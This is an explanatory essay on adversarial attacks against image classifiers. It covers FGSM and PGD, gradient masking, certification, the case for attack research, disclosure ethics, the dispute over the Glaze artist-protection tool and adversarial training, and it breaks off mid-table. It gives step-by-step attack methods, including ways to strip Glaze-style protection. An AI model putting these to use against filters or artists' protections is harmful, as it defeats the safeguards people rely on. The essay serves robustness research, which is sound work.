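# Why attack research guides the defence of vision models, and which defences hold up

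## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although a person would still label it correctly. Most of the research concerns images. An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel for a colour one. It computes a score for each possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. An attacker can turn a right answer into a wrong one by changing many of the pixel values so slightly that the picture looks the same to a viewer.

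Some attackers have an obvious motive, such as getting a forbidden image past a filter. Searching for adversarial examples can also reveal rare failures that ordinary testing misses. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) show in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails once in a billion random cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault.

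A defence is any change to a model, its training or the handling of its inputs that is meant to make such attacks fail. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) put the literature at more than 3,000 papers and complained that readers often could not tell which defences improved robustness and which only defeated the usual tests.

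### The discovery

Spammers were padding their messages with innocent words to get past filters long before neural networks became standard in image recognition. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which first appeared in 2013, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) used calculus instead of this kind of guesswork. They computed the gradient of a classifier's score, which is the rate at which the score changes as each input number changes, and moved the input along it in small steps while staying within a fixed distance of the original. The method made a simple classifier classify a handwritten 3 as a 7. It also hid malicious PDF files from detectors. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear detector. Attackers who did not know the detector's weights did nearly as well by training a substitute on only 100 files.

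Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial examples in deep networks and named them. For every image they tried, they could compute a nearly identical one that the network misclassified. In one set of pictures, AlexNet labelled every altered image an ostrich. A digit classifier was still right 51% of the time when random noise made the digits hardly readable, but 0% of the time when the пixels were changed by computed amounts about a sixteenth as large. Some of the altered images also fooled networks that had a different design or had learned from different pictures. Of the examples computed against one small digit network, 20.3% fooled a smaller one.

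### Threat models, norms and budgets

An attacker who may repaint a picture entirely can fool any classifier, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states the assumptions about what the attacker knows, wants and may change. The attacker may want any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack).

The strictest assumption about an attacker's knowledge is the white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the model's weights and the whole defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend this assumption, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows its design. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see inside the model but may be able to send it inputs and read its answers. A transfer attack needs even less access, since the attacker computes the adversarial example on one model and uses it against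 another. A defence that really withstands white-box attackers also withstands the others, but one that withstands only the weaker attacks may still fail against a white-box attacker.

What the attacker may change is usually a matter of size. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed, and a norm is the rule for measuring the change. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1 and δ standing for the list of changes, two norms dominate:

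- the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|;
- the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance over all values, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets permit quite different attacks. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, an attacker may change every value in the image, but none by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the attacker may change a single value by half its range, or spread the change evenly over all 3,072 values of a small colour image, moving each by only about 2.3 steps.

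Three collections of labelled images recur throughout the field.

| Dataset | Contents | Values per image | Usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Grey images of handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 784 | ℓ∞ 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour images in ten classes, 32 × 32 pixels | 3,072 | ℓ∞ 8/255 or ℓ2 0.5 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, usually in 1,000 classes | about 150,000 at the common size of 224 × 224 | ℓ∞ 4/255 |

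Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used the MNIST figure in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, and the others are the leaderboard settings of Croce and colleagues. MNIST allows such a large budget because nearly all its pixels are either black or white. Even so, the budget could not be much larger, because above 0.5 an attacker could turn every image the same flat grey.

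The choice of 8/255 has critics. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports experiments in which even simple detectors identify images altered at that budget almost perfectly, and warns that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over well to larger ones. Small norms also exclude most of what a real attacker could do, such as rotating the picture or putting a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues concede this but defend the budgets as a minimum test, because a model that fails against tiny pixel changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted attackers.

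Once the threat model is fixed, two percentages describe a classifier's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specific attack has altered them within a given budget. Reports of robust accuracy need to name the attack because the same classifier can score differently under different attacks.

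### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each input value xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and sums the results, so its score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, plus a constant. If the attacker adds δ to the image, the score changes by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best attack raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative. Every term then increases the score, so if the weights have average absolute value m, the score rises by ε × m × n.

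Suppose a linear classifier scores a CIFAR-10 image of n = 3,072 values, every weight has size m = 0.01, and each value changes by ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the changes are aligned, so that they all push the score the same way, it moves by ε × m × n, or about 0.96. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by ε × m × √n, or about 0.017. The aligned change is about 55 times as effective (the square root of 3,072), though both alter each value by the same amount. For an ImageNet photograph of 150,000 values, the ratio is nearly 390. This is why a classifier can withstand heavy random noise but be fooled by a faint pattern aligned with its weights.

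Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25.

They then carried the idea over to neural networks. A network has no single list of weights on its inputs, but it does have a loss, a number that measures how badly its output fits the correct label, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels plays the part of the weights for small changes. The best change under the linear approximation is therefore

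x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)),

where x is the image, y its correct label, L the loss and ∇ₓL the gradient. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs one gradient, which a computer obtains about as cheaply as it does in an ordinary training step. On MNIST, again at 0.25, it made a stronger network misread 89.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers.

Linearity may not be why deep networks are vulnerable. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which contradicts the assumption behind the linear account. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) presents that account alongside a rival one, in which networks rely on image features that predict the label but can be flipped by small changes. FGSM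 works as an attack whichever account is right.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss only near the current image, and it may point the wrong way at the edge of the perturbation budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. In the ℓ∞ version, the attacker proceeds as follows.

1. Add a small random change to the original image, inside the budget.
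2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every value by a small step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region: reset any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the nearest permitted value, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the attack as a success if any run ends in a wrong label.

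Steps 2 to 4 can be written as one formula, xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))), where Π is the projection. If a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale and the budget is 8, it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If a step of 2 takes it from 107 to 109, the projection returns it to 108. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient rather than its sign, and the projection shrinks the whole change until its length is back within ε.

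For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of size 2 to produce training examples and 20 steps for their hardest test. Seven steps of size 2 total 14, well over the budget of 8, so the attack can cross the permitted region and change direction on the way.

### What a failed attack leaves open

When an attack succeeds, anyone can confirm it by feeding the altered image to the model and seeing the wrong label. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial example within the budget, or there may be thousands that the search missed. Robust accuracy measured by attacks is therefore an upper bound on true robustness, the share of images that the model would label correctly under every permitted change.

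A model's measured robustness can vary widely with the attack used to test it. One CIFAR-10 model from Mądry and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. At the same budget of 8/255, it scored 86.0% against a transfer attack from an ordinarily trained copy of the network, 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20. Only the 20-step figure is of much use as an estimate of robustness, and a better attack could still lower it.

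Attacks also fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. In Biggio and colleagues' first experiments, neural networks seemed much harder to evade than simpler detectors because the networks' scores were almost flat away from the decision boundary, which left the gradient too small to guide the attack. The attack succeeded when they added a term that pulled the malicious files towards typical harmless ones.

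*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) shows that PGD can fail because of the scale of a network's scores. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 doesn't change the network's answers, but it makes the network so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, and PGD stalls. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defence with roughly this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant let PGD find adversarial examples it had missed. This is gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. The remedy is an adaptive attack, which the tester designs for a particular defence with full knowledge of how it works. The paper also introduced AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that became the standard first test.

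*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a model's "obscurity" to an attack as the gap between the model's true risk and the risk measured using that attack. One defence, which cleaned up ImageNet pictures before classifying them, had 75% accuracy in the original kind of test and 0% under a stronger attack.

### Bounds from below

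A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the model's answer on a given input. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly and that have such a proof, so it is a lower bound on true robustness. An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, or the method of proof may be too crude to show that it is robust.

For a single image, an attack and a verifier bound the same quantity from opposite sides. In *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which describes a program for verifying networks, this quantity is the smallest margin by which the correct label's score beats its closest rival's under any permitted change to the image. Suppose PGD finds a change that reduces the margin to 0.4, and the verifier proves that no permitted change can reduce it below −0.2. A negative margin means a wrong answer, so the image remains undecided. It would be broken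 if PGD had reached −0.1, and safe if the verifier had proved a lower bound of 0.1.

A hypothetical model correctly labels 900 of 1,000 test images, so its clean accuracy is 90%. FGSM finds adversarial examples for 200 of the 900, which leaves a robust accuracy of 70%. PGD with many restarts finds them for those 200 and another 150, lowering robust accuracy to 55%. A verifier then proves 400 of the remaining 550 images safe, for a certified accuracy of 40%. The true robust accuracy is between 40% and 55%, because the other 150 images have been neither successfully attacked nor proved safe.

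Suppose that a new attack breaks 60 of these images and a more precise verifier certifies 50 others. The range narrows to 45–49%, with 40 images still undecided. The 410 broken images can never be certified, and the 450 certified images are safe from any future attack within this budget, provided the proofs are correct.

Real ranges are often much wider, and a weak verifier can be the cause. In *SDP-CROWN* (2025), attacks put the upper bound on one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy at 59.5%. The paper's own verifier certified 49.5% of the images, three older ones certified 3%, and another certified none. The last result alone could make a fairly robust network look defenceless. Croce and colleagues left certificates off their leaderboard because the lower bound is often far too low for networks not trained for certification.

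Papers that report error instead of accuracy reverse the two bounds, so PGD gives the lower one. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) reports error, and its verifier tightened both bounds for every network it tested. Even a perfect verifier covers only the images it examines, and Carlini and colleagues stress that a certificate for one image proves nothing about new images.

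## The argument that new attacks are needed to build robust models

Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and it falls only when somebody finds a better attack. Many researchers conclude that the field cannot build robust models unless people keep developing new attacks.

1. The people who design a defence tend to miss its weaknesses.
2. A defence must withstand an attacker who knows how it works.
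3. No fixed test can stand in for that attacker.
4. Therefore someone has to devise new attacks before anyone can tell which defences work, and researchers who cannot tell will build on defences that don't.

The most persistent advocate of this view is Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who has worked at Google and Anthropic. Carlini (2024) reckons in *Why I attack* that he has co-authored more attacks on defences against adversarial examples than everyone else in the field combined. He admits that he attacks defences mainly because he enjoys it, so his case for attacks deserves as much suspicion as a designer's case for a defence.

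### Testing the premises

A mistake in ordinary machine-learning code usually makes a model look worse, so its author looks for the cause, but a mistake in an attack makes the defence look better. If the tester chooses a bad step size, for example, the attack fools the model on fewer images, and the tester welcomes the result. Carlini and colleagues observe that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable error like this, and that people who have worked hard on a defence readily believe in it once the standard attacks fail. Effort alone does not prevent this, as Carlini shows in the slides for a talk, *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*. He notes that the defence papers at a 2018 conference gave about half their space to evaluation, yet most of the defences his team tested failed.

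Still, designers can catch some of their own errors. An attack with many steps should break more images than an attack with one step, and a very large budget should reduce any classifier to guessing. If either does not happen, the attack is faulty. Carlini and colleagues list dozens of such checks, but they warn that a useless defence could pass them all. Outside testing can also be slow. One team that re-examined published defences spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, which is why Carlini and colleagues want designers to release their code and trained models.

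Kerckhoffs's principle requires a defence to survive an attacker who knows how it works, but it allows some secrets. Cryptographers publish the method of encryption and hide only the key. Similarly, Carlini and colleagues let a defender hide information that is easy to replace after a leak and that an attacker cannot work out by querying the system. This includes fresh random noise for each image, but not a fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the vector.

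How much else the attacker should know depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for studying defences:

- to stop real adversaries, such as spammers or people trying to get pornography past a filter;
- to learn how a system behaves in the worst case;
- to measure how far machines are from human abilities, since classifiers that rival people on ordinary images can do no better than guessing on slightly altered ones.

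A company worried about spammers may reasonably assume that the spammers cannot read its model's weights. Someone studying the worst case, or the gap between machines and people, has no particular attacker in mind and so no reason to assume a weak one. The security cases also vary. Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone has much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, a common example in the literature. It is also unclear whether real attackers use gradients at all.

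The premise about fixed tests is the strongest of the three. Carlini writes in his essay that "there is no single benchmark for security." Researchers test an ordinary classifier on a fixed set of images. Carlini's slides turn this into a robustness test by changing one line of code, so that the program tests the model on A(x_test, model) instead of x_test, where A is the attack. The test images now depend on the model, and a comparison of two models is fair only if A works equally well against both. There is little reason to expect a standard attack to do so, because its designers tuned it against the defences they knew. A new defence may stall it by accident, as very large scores stalled PGD. A fixed test can therefore show that a defence fails, but not that it is robust.

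These premises support a slightly weaker conclusion than the usual one. Each new defence needs an attack designed for it, but that attack may consist entirely of existing techniques. The premises also do not show that attacks lead to better models, which depends on what designers can do with the attacks.

### What designers can do with an attack

The most direct way to use attacks to build robust models is adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the model while it is learning and trains it on the resulting images. Carlini's slides list this as the first class of effective defences and leave the entry for the second blank. But the attack has to run at every training step, so speed matters more than novelty, and PGD has been available for the purpose since 2017. The success of adversarial training shows that models benefit from attacks, but not that they benefit from new ones.

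Measuring a model's robustness requires more than one kind of attack. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing a model with the same attack used to train it, because the model may have learned to resist only that attack, for instance by masking its gradients. A better attack corrects the ranking of defences and saves other researchers from copying one that failed, though it may not show them what to do instead.

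Diagnosing why a defence failed gives researchers ideas for better ones, because it identifies a fault that many systems share. Carlini draws a parallel with his early work on Chrome browser extensions, more than half of which turned out to be vulnerable. The developers fixed the bugs he and his adviser reported, but the two still published their findings because other developers would otherwise have kept making the same kind of mistake. Gradient masking is a similarly shared fault in defences for vision models. Once researchers knew of it, they could check any new defence for it by trying a transfer attack, or by searching for adversarial examples using only the model's outputs. If either method works better than the white-box attack, masked gradients are the likely cause.

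### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers trust a cipher after other experts have tried for years to break it and failed. If the same process worked for classifiers, researchers would normally break many defences before finding a sound one. In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini said the field compared badly with cryptography. The public competition to choose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) took less than six years and produced a cipher he called "basically perfect". After more than six years of work on adversarial examples, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break.

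His earlier slides suggest why. They compare how often an attack succeeds in three fields, using rough figures that he credits to David Evans.

| Field | Success rate against a sound system | Success rate that counts as a break |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Computer systems | 2⁻³², about 1 in 4 billion | 2⁻²⁰, about 1 in a million |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹, or 1 in 2 | 2⁰, or every time |

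Cryptographers call a cipher broken even if an attack only doubles a negligible chance of success. A classifier with 50% robust accuracy is considered good, yet an attacker with ten images to try would almost certainly get one through, since all ten would fail only once in 1,024 times if the outcomes were independent. Attacks on classifiers therefore mostly show whether a defence gives partial protection or none, while those on ciphers find tiny flaws in designs that are already excellent.

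The two fields also differ in how well they can define their goals. Carlini's slides show an image beside altered versions that all lie at an ℓ2 distance of 75 from it, and he concludes that the field resembles cryptography before Claude Shannon, who defined secrecy mathematically in the 1940s. Nobody has yet found a mathematical definition of "a change that leaves the content of the picture alone", and distance in pixel values is only a rough substitute.

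In the 2022 talk, Carlini credits the field with some progress. Researchers who tried hard had learned to evaluate defences correctly, as one would expect if the argument for attacks is right. But the result that surprised him most was certified robustness on ImageNet, an advance in proofs that fits poorly with the claim that attacks must come first.

### Whether publishing attacks helps attackers

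Anyone can read a published attack, including people who intend to use it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe when publication prevents more misuse than it enables. This depends partly on whether attackers would have found the method anyway and whether they have the skill to apply it. Publication most helps attackers who could use the method but could not have discovered it. The balance also depends on whether defenders have a remedy, how much money and effort it requires, and how easily it spreads.

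Software bugs usually meet the defenders' conditions, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and users' computers install it automatically. Locks don't meet those conditions. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research harms security in a significant fraction of cases, and does so more often than publishing computer security research, because the misuse of AI tends to exploit social habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals have already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone.

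They write about the misuse of AI systems, and their conditions give a mixed answer when applied to adversarial examples. A company can quickly replace a classifier on its own servers, so a remedy would spread easily, but no complete remedy exists. However, publishing an attack on a defence that nobody uses puts nobody at risk. Carlini says this was the case in 2018, when he and his colleagues told the defences' designers about their attacks and then published without delay.

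Since then he has decided case by case, asking mainly whether anyone can repair the flaw. His team could spend under $100 on expired web addresses that once hosted training images and put malicious pictures there. The team warned the owners of the affected datasets, who added checks before the paper appeared. When he found a way to extract training data from ChatGPT, he gave OpenAI 90 days to fix it. If someone broke AES encryption, he would favour publishing almost at once, because no repair could protect files that attackers had already copied and each day of delay would add victims.

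His practice on disclosure depends on whether the people at risk can act on the news, as well as on whether the flaw can be repaired. For example, as a first-year student at Berkeley, he found a flaw that let him change other students' enrolment. It would have been easy to patch, but everyone who had built the system had left. He kept quiet for four years because students had to use the system and a warning would not have helped them.

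Carlini also argues that others would have found some of his attacks anyway. He worked out how to steal part of a language model through its public interface, and another researcher published the same attack a week after he did. Shevlane and Dafoe would give this argument limited weight. They take into account the chance that attackers will discover a method independently, but they reject the excuse that another scientist would soon have published it, because every scientist could say the same. They suggest that researchers ask what policy they would want the whole field to follow.

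### The dispute over Glaze

A fierce dispute over disclosure concerns Glaze, a free tool for artists from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago. Glaze reverses the usual roles, because the artist makes the small change to the image and the attacker tries to remove it. Someone can copy an artist's style by fine-tuning an image generator, which means training it further on a few of the artist's pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) describes barely visible changes that mislead a generator trained on the altered pictures. According to the Glaze website, a person might see an ordinary charcoal portrait while the model processes it as something like a Jackson Pollock painting.

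In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the code for IMPRESS, an early attack, and reported several limitations. They objected that the evaluation relied on automated scores instead of human judges and that the attack did poorly on contemporary artists' work.

Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) set out to answer those objections in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*. The team, which included Carlini, tested Glaze and two similar tools on work by five historical and five contemporary artists. They fine-tuned a generator on 18 protected pictures by each artist, then asked paid annotators to compare its output with that of a generator fine-tuned on unprotected pictures. Annotators would prefer the output of the generator fine-tuned on protected pictures about 50% of the time if the protection were useless,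 and almost never if it were very strong.

The best single attack, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a protected picture and then runs it through a program that enlarges and cleans up noisy images. Its median score exceeded 40% against every tool, and it did as well on contemporary artists as on historical ones. Glaze's designers had tested a similar attack, which compressed the picture before enlarging it, and claimed that Glaze protected against it. Hönig and colleagues replaced the compression with noise, a variation the designers had missed. The study was small, however, and protection varied considerably between artists. The annotators were not artists, because most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part.

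Hönig and colleagues sent their results to the makers of the tools before publishing. The Glaze team confirmed that the attack removed much of version 1's protection and had some effect on version 2.0. The team objected that the attack also damaged the pictures, especially faces and textured art, and announced version 2.1, which added protection against the attack. It later updated its reply to acknowledge that the attackers' own code produced better images than the team's reconstruction of the attack.

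The two sides still disagree about what an artist should conclude. Carlini compares Glaze to a broken cipher, because a forger can save protected pictures today and wait for an attack, and later versions of Glaze can't protect those copies. He therefore thinks it was right to publish the attack as early as possible, before more artists relied on the tool. Hönig and colleagues add that false confidence may lead artists to post work they would otherwise have kept private.

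Zhao's team takes the paper to mean that imperfect protection is worse than none, and disagrees. It argues that virus scanners, firewalls and spam filters are useful despite being imperfect, and that artists are being harmed now, while laws and court cases may take years. The team believes most artists understand that the struggle is continuing and will treat their pictures again as the tool improves. It also warns on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution". The quarrel became personal as well. Carlini wrote his essay in reply to online messages in which, by his account, Zhao doubted that he cared about improving security.

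Carlini has the better case on the timing of publication. Unlike a spam filter, which can be updated to protect future mail, Glaze cannot be updated to protect a picture that a forger already has. The attack also used techniques that existed before the tools did, so it gave skilled forgers little help, though it may have saved unskilled ones some trouble. It is harder to say whether artists are better off with Glaze. Scientific American reports that such tools have given artists "much-needed peace of mind". That could harm artists who would otherwise have kept their pictures offline, but not those who have to post them to find work. Neither side has measured how many artists are in each group.

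The Glaze team keeps its source code closed to make adaptive attacks harder, which goes against Kerckhoffs's principle. This did not prevent the next attack, *LightShed* (2025), in which Hanna Foerster, Sasha Behrouzi and colleagues used the protection tools themselves to produce altered pictures and learned from these to recognise and remove the changes. Their method detected 99.98% of pictures altered by NightShade, another such tool, with no false alarms, and they reported that it also worked against Glaze. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of the researchers, said in TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) that he saw the work as an opportunity to develop better protection together.

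### Attacks without progress, and proofs without attacks

Glaze has been attacked, repaired and attacked again. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also see little progress in the wider field. They describe robustness to small image changes as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved after a decade, even though researchers know what counts as a wrong answer, how much the attacker may change and how to follow the gradient to an adversarial example. They expect language models to be harder still, because nobody has formally defined a harmful answer, gradients are less useful for text, which changes in discrete steps, and people still find better attacks than programs do.

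Carlini also co-wrote this paper, in which Rando and colleagues still accept attack research that exposes real vulnerabilities or advances scientific understanding. They want each paper to state which purpose it serves. For scientific work, they recommend narrow, well-defined problems on which researchers can measure progress. By that standard, breaking another obscure defence with a familiar method achieves little.

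By their account, ten years of attacks have not solved the best-defined problem in the field, so attacks alone are not enough to produce robust models. Attacks may still be necessary, because without them researchers would have counted the broken defences as successes and would not know how slow progress had been.

Even that weaker claim can be challenged, because no attack can break a correct proof of robustness. In principle, designers could build robust models by improving such proofs and never attack anything. Carlini and colleagues agreed in 2019 that proofs are preferable, but judged that the best unproven defences were often far more robust, by orders of magnitude on some estimates. Proofs have improved since then, but they still cover only the changes their designers chose to include. A proof about small pixel changes, for example, gives no assurance about rotated pictures. Researchers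 need attacks to find out which of the omitted changes matter.

### Evidence that would support or weaken the argument

The claim about blind spots is wrong or out of date if outsiders who retest defences usually confirm the designers' figures for the same model and budget. The claim about fixed tests would weaken if a standard suite such as AutoAttack gave nearly the same results as adaptive attacks, including on kinds of defence that its creators had never seen. If a program could write a good adaptive attack for each new defence, the field would still need new attacks but would depend much less on people like Carlini to invent them.

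It is harder to show that attacks help people build better models than to show that they are needed to measure robustness. A long list of broken defences is evidence only for the second claim. Good evidence for the first would be a case in which an attack exposed a general fault, designers avoided it, and the resulting models withstood years of independent testing. To isolate the value of new attacks as training material, researchers could train the same network on the same data, once with an old attack and once with a new one, give both runs equal computing time, and test both models with a third attack. The argument would be much weaker if most gains in robustness came from larger networks, more data or better proofs.

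## Training experiments: how adversarial training works

Adversarial training is well suited to controlled experiments. Researchers can change one part of the procedure, such as the number of attack steps, keep the rest fixed and compare the resulting models. This can show them what made a model more robust, which they could not learn from a list of surviving and broken defences.

### The min-max objective

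Ordinary training looks for the weights that make the average loss on the training images as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the set of permitted changes, and E for the average over images x and their correct labels y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the change δ that does the most damage to this network. The designer solves the outer minimum by finding weights for which even the worst change does little damage. Statisticians had studied problems of this form since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

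If a designer could solve the inner problem exactly and bring the loss close to zero, no permitted change would fool the network on the training images. But PGD only approximates the maximum, so a low training loss may mean either that the network is robust or that the attack has stopped working.

Mądry and colleagues looked for signs that PGD was missing much worse changes. They ran PGD on each of several test images from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at widely separated points, but the losses there were nearly the same, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, but acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might exist where PGD could not find them.

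### One training step and its cost

A single step of adversarial training with PGD goes as follows.

1. Take a small batch of training images and their correct labels.
2. Run PGD against the network as it currently stands, and keep the altered version of each image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, still using the correct labels, and the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights.
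4. Change the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.
5. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

Suppose the network assigns a 90% probability to the label "cat" for a picture of a cat. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, about 0.11. PGD alters the picture until the probability falls to 20%, and the loss rises to 1.61. The training update then raises that probability for the altered picture. The weights will be different the next time this picture comes up, so PGD has to compute a new change.

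Step 4 needs justification because the worst change depends on the weights, but the update treats it as fixed. Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum, but neither condition holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues therefore relied on experiments, and found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

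The attack takes most of the compute in adversarial training. A forward pass computes the network's output for an image, and a backward pass works back through the network to compute a gradient. An ordinary training step needs one of each, and so does every PGD step. Training with a 10-step attack therefore takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch, ten for the attack and one for the weight update, which is 11 times the compute of ordinary training. FGSM has only one step, so training with it takes two of each.

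Measured times agree with this count. In *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020), one pass through the CIFAR-10 training images took 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with 7-step PGD. PGD took about four times as long, which matches the predicted ratio of 8 to 2. An earlier method, "free" adversarial training, took 13 seconds because it uses the same backward pass to update both the image and the weights. It repeats each batch several times so that the changes to the images can build up.

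### The first results

For MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained a small network against 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, with a budget of 0.3. A copy trained without attacks had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, but FGSM reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. The adversarially trained network had a clean accuracy of 98.8% and still classified 89.3% of the images correctly under their strongest attack, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts.

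MNIST is an unusually easy case, however. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that rounding every pixel to black or white alone makes a digit classifier about as robust as adversarial training does. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3, but rounding returns it to 0.

The CIFAR-10 result was weaker but more informative, since no such trick exists for colour photographs. The model reached 45.8% robust accuracy, far more than an undefended network achieves, but its clean accuracy was about eight points below the 95.2% that ordinary training gave the same design. The method has held up better than most when outsiders have attacked it.

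Network size also mattered. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, even though ordinary training made networks of the same size accurate. A robust classifier has to give the right answer throughout a small region around each image, and the boundary that separates these regions is more complicated than one that separates only the images themselves.

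### When the training attack is too weak

FGSM would greatly reduce the computation needed for adversarial training, but Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples at large budgets had no robustness to PGD. Tramèr and colleagues explained why. With a one-step attack in place of the true maximum, training can reach a low loss whether or not the network becomes robust, and nothing in the training loss favours robustness. The network's loss may instead become so sharply curved around each training image that the gradient there points in a useless direction, and FGSM then produces harmless changes.

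They demonstrated the problem on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier that another team had trained against a one-step attack similar to FGSM. The accuracies below are for a budget of 16/256.

| Attack | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| One step | 30.4% | 73.4% |
| Small random step, then one gradient step | 20.0% | 35.2% |
| Two gradient steps | 13.7% | 41.7% |

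The network looked almost as accurate against the attack used in training as on unaltered images. When the attack began with a random step, which moved the image out of the curved region, accuracy fell by more than half, although the attack still computed only one gradient. This attack was also more effective than one with two gradient steps, which means the gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. Examples transferred from an undefended network also caused more errors than the white-box one-step attack, which is the usual sign of gradient masking.

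Adversarial training had weakened the one-step attack itself, so the network had not merely memorised what one-step examples look like. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by computing one-step examples on the trained network and testing them on an undefended one. These transfer attacks reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 68.9%, while examples computed on the ordinary Inception v3 reduced it to 60.8%.

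Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the training examples from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network being trained cannot affect how strong those examples are. Compared with one-step training, it raised a larger ImageNet classifier's accuracy under the worst of a set of transfer attacks from 65.5% to 73.0%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The method helps only against attackers who cannot see the weights. White-box attackers who used several steps, or a random step first, did about as well as before.

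### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM training could work after all if the attack started from a random point within the budget. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 with different attacks, then tested each trained network against PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts, at a budget of 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
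|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step 8/255 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
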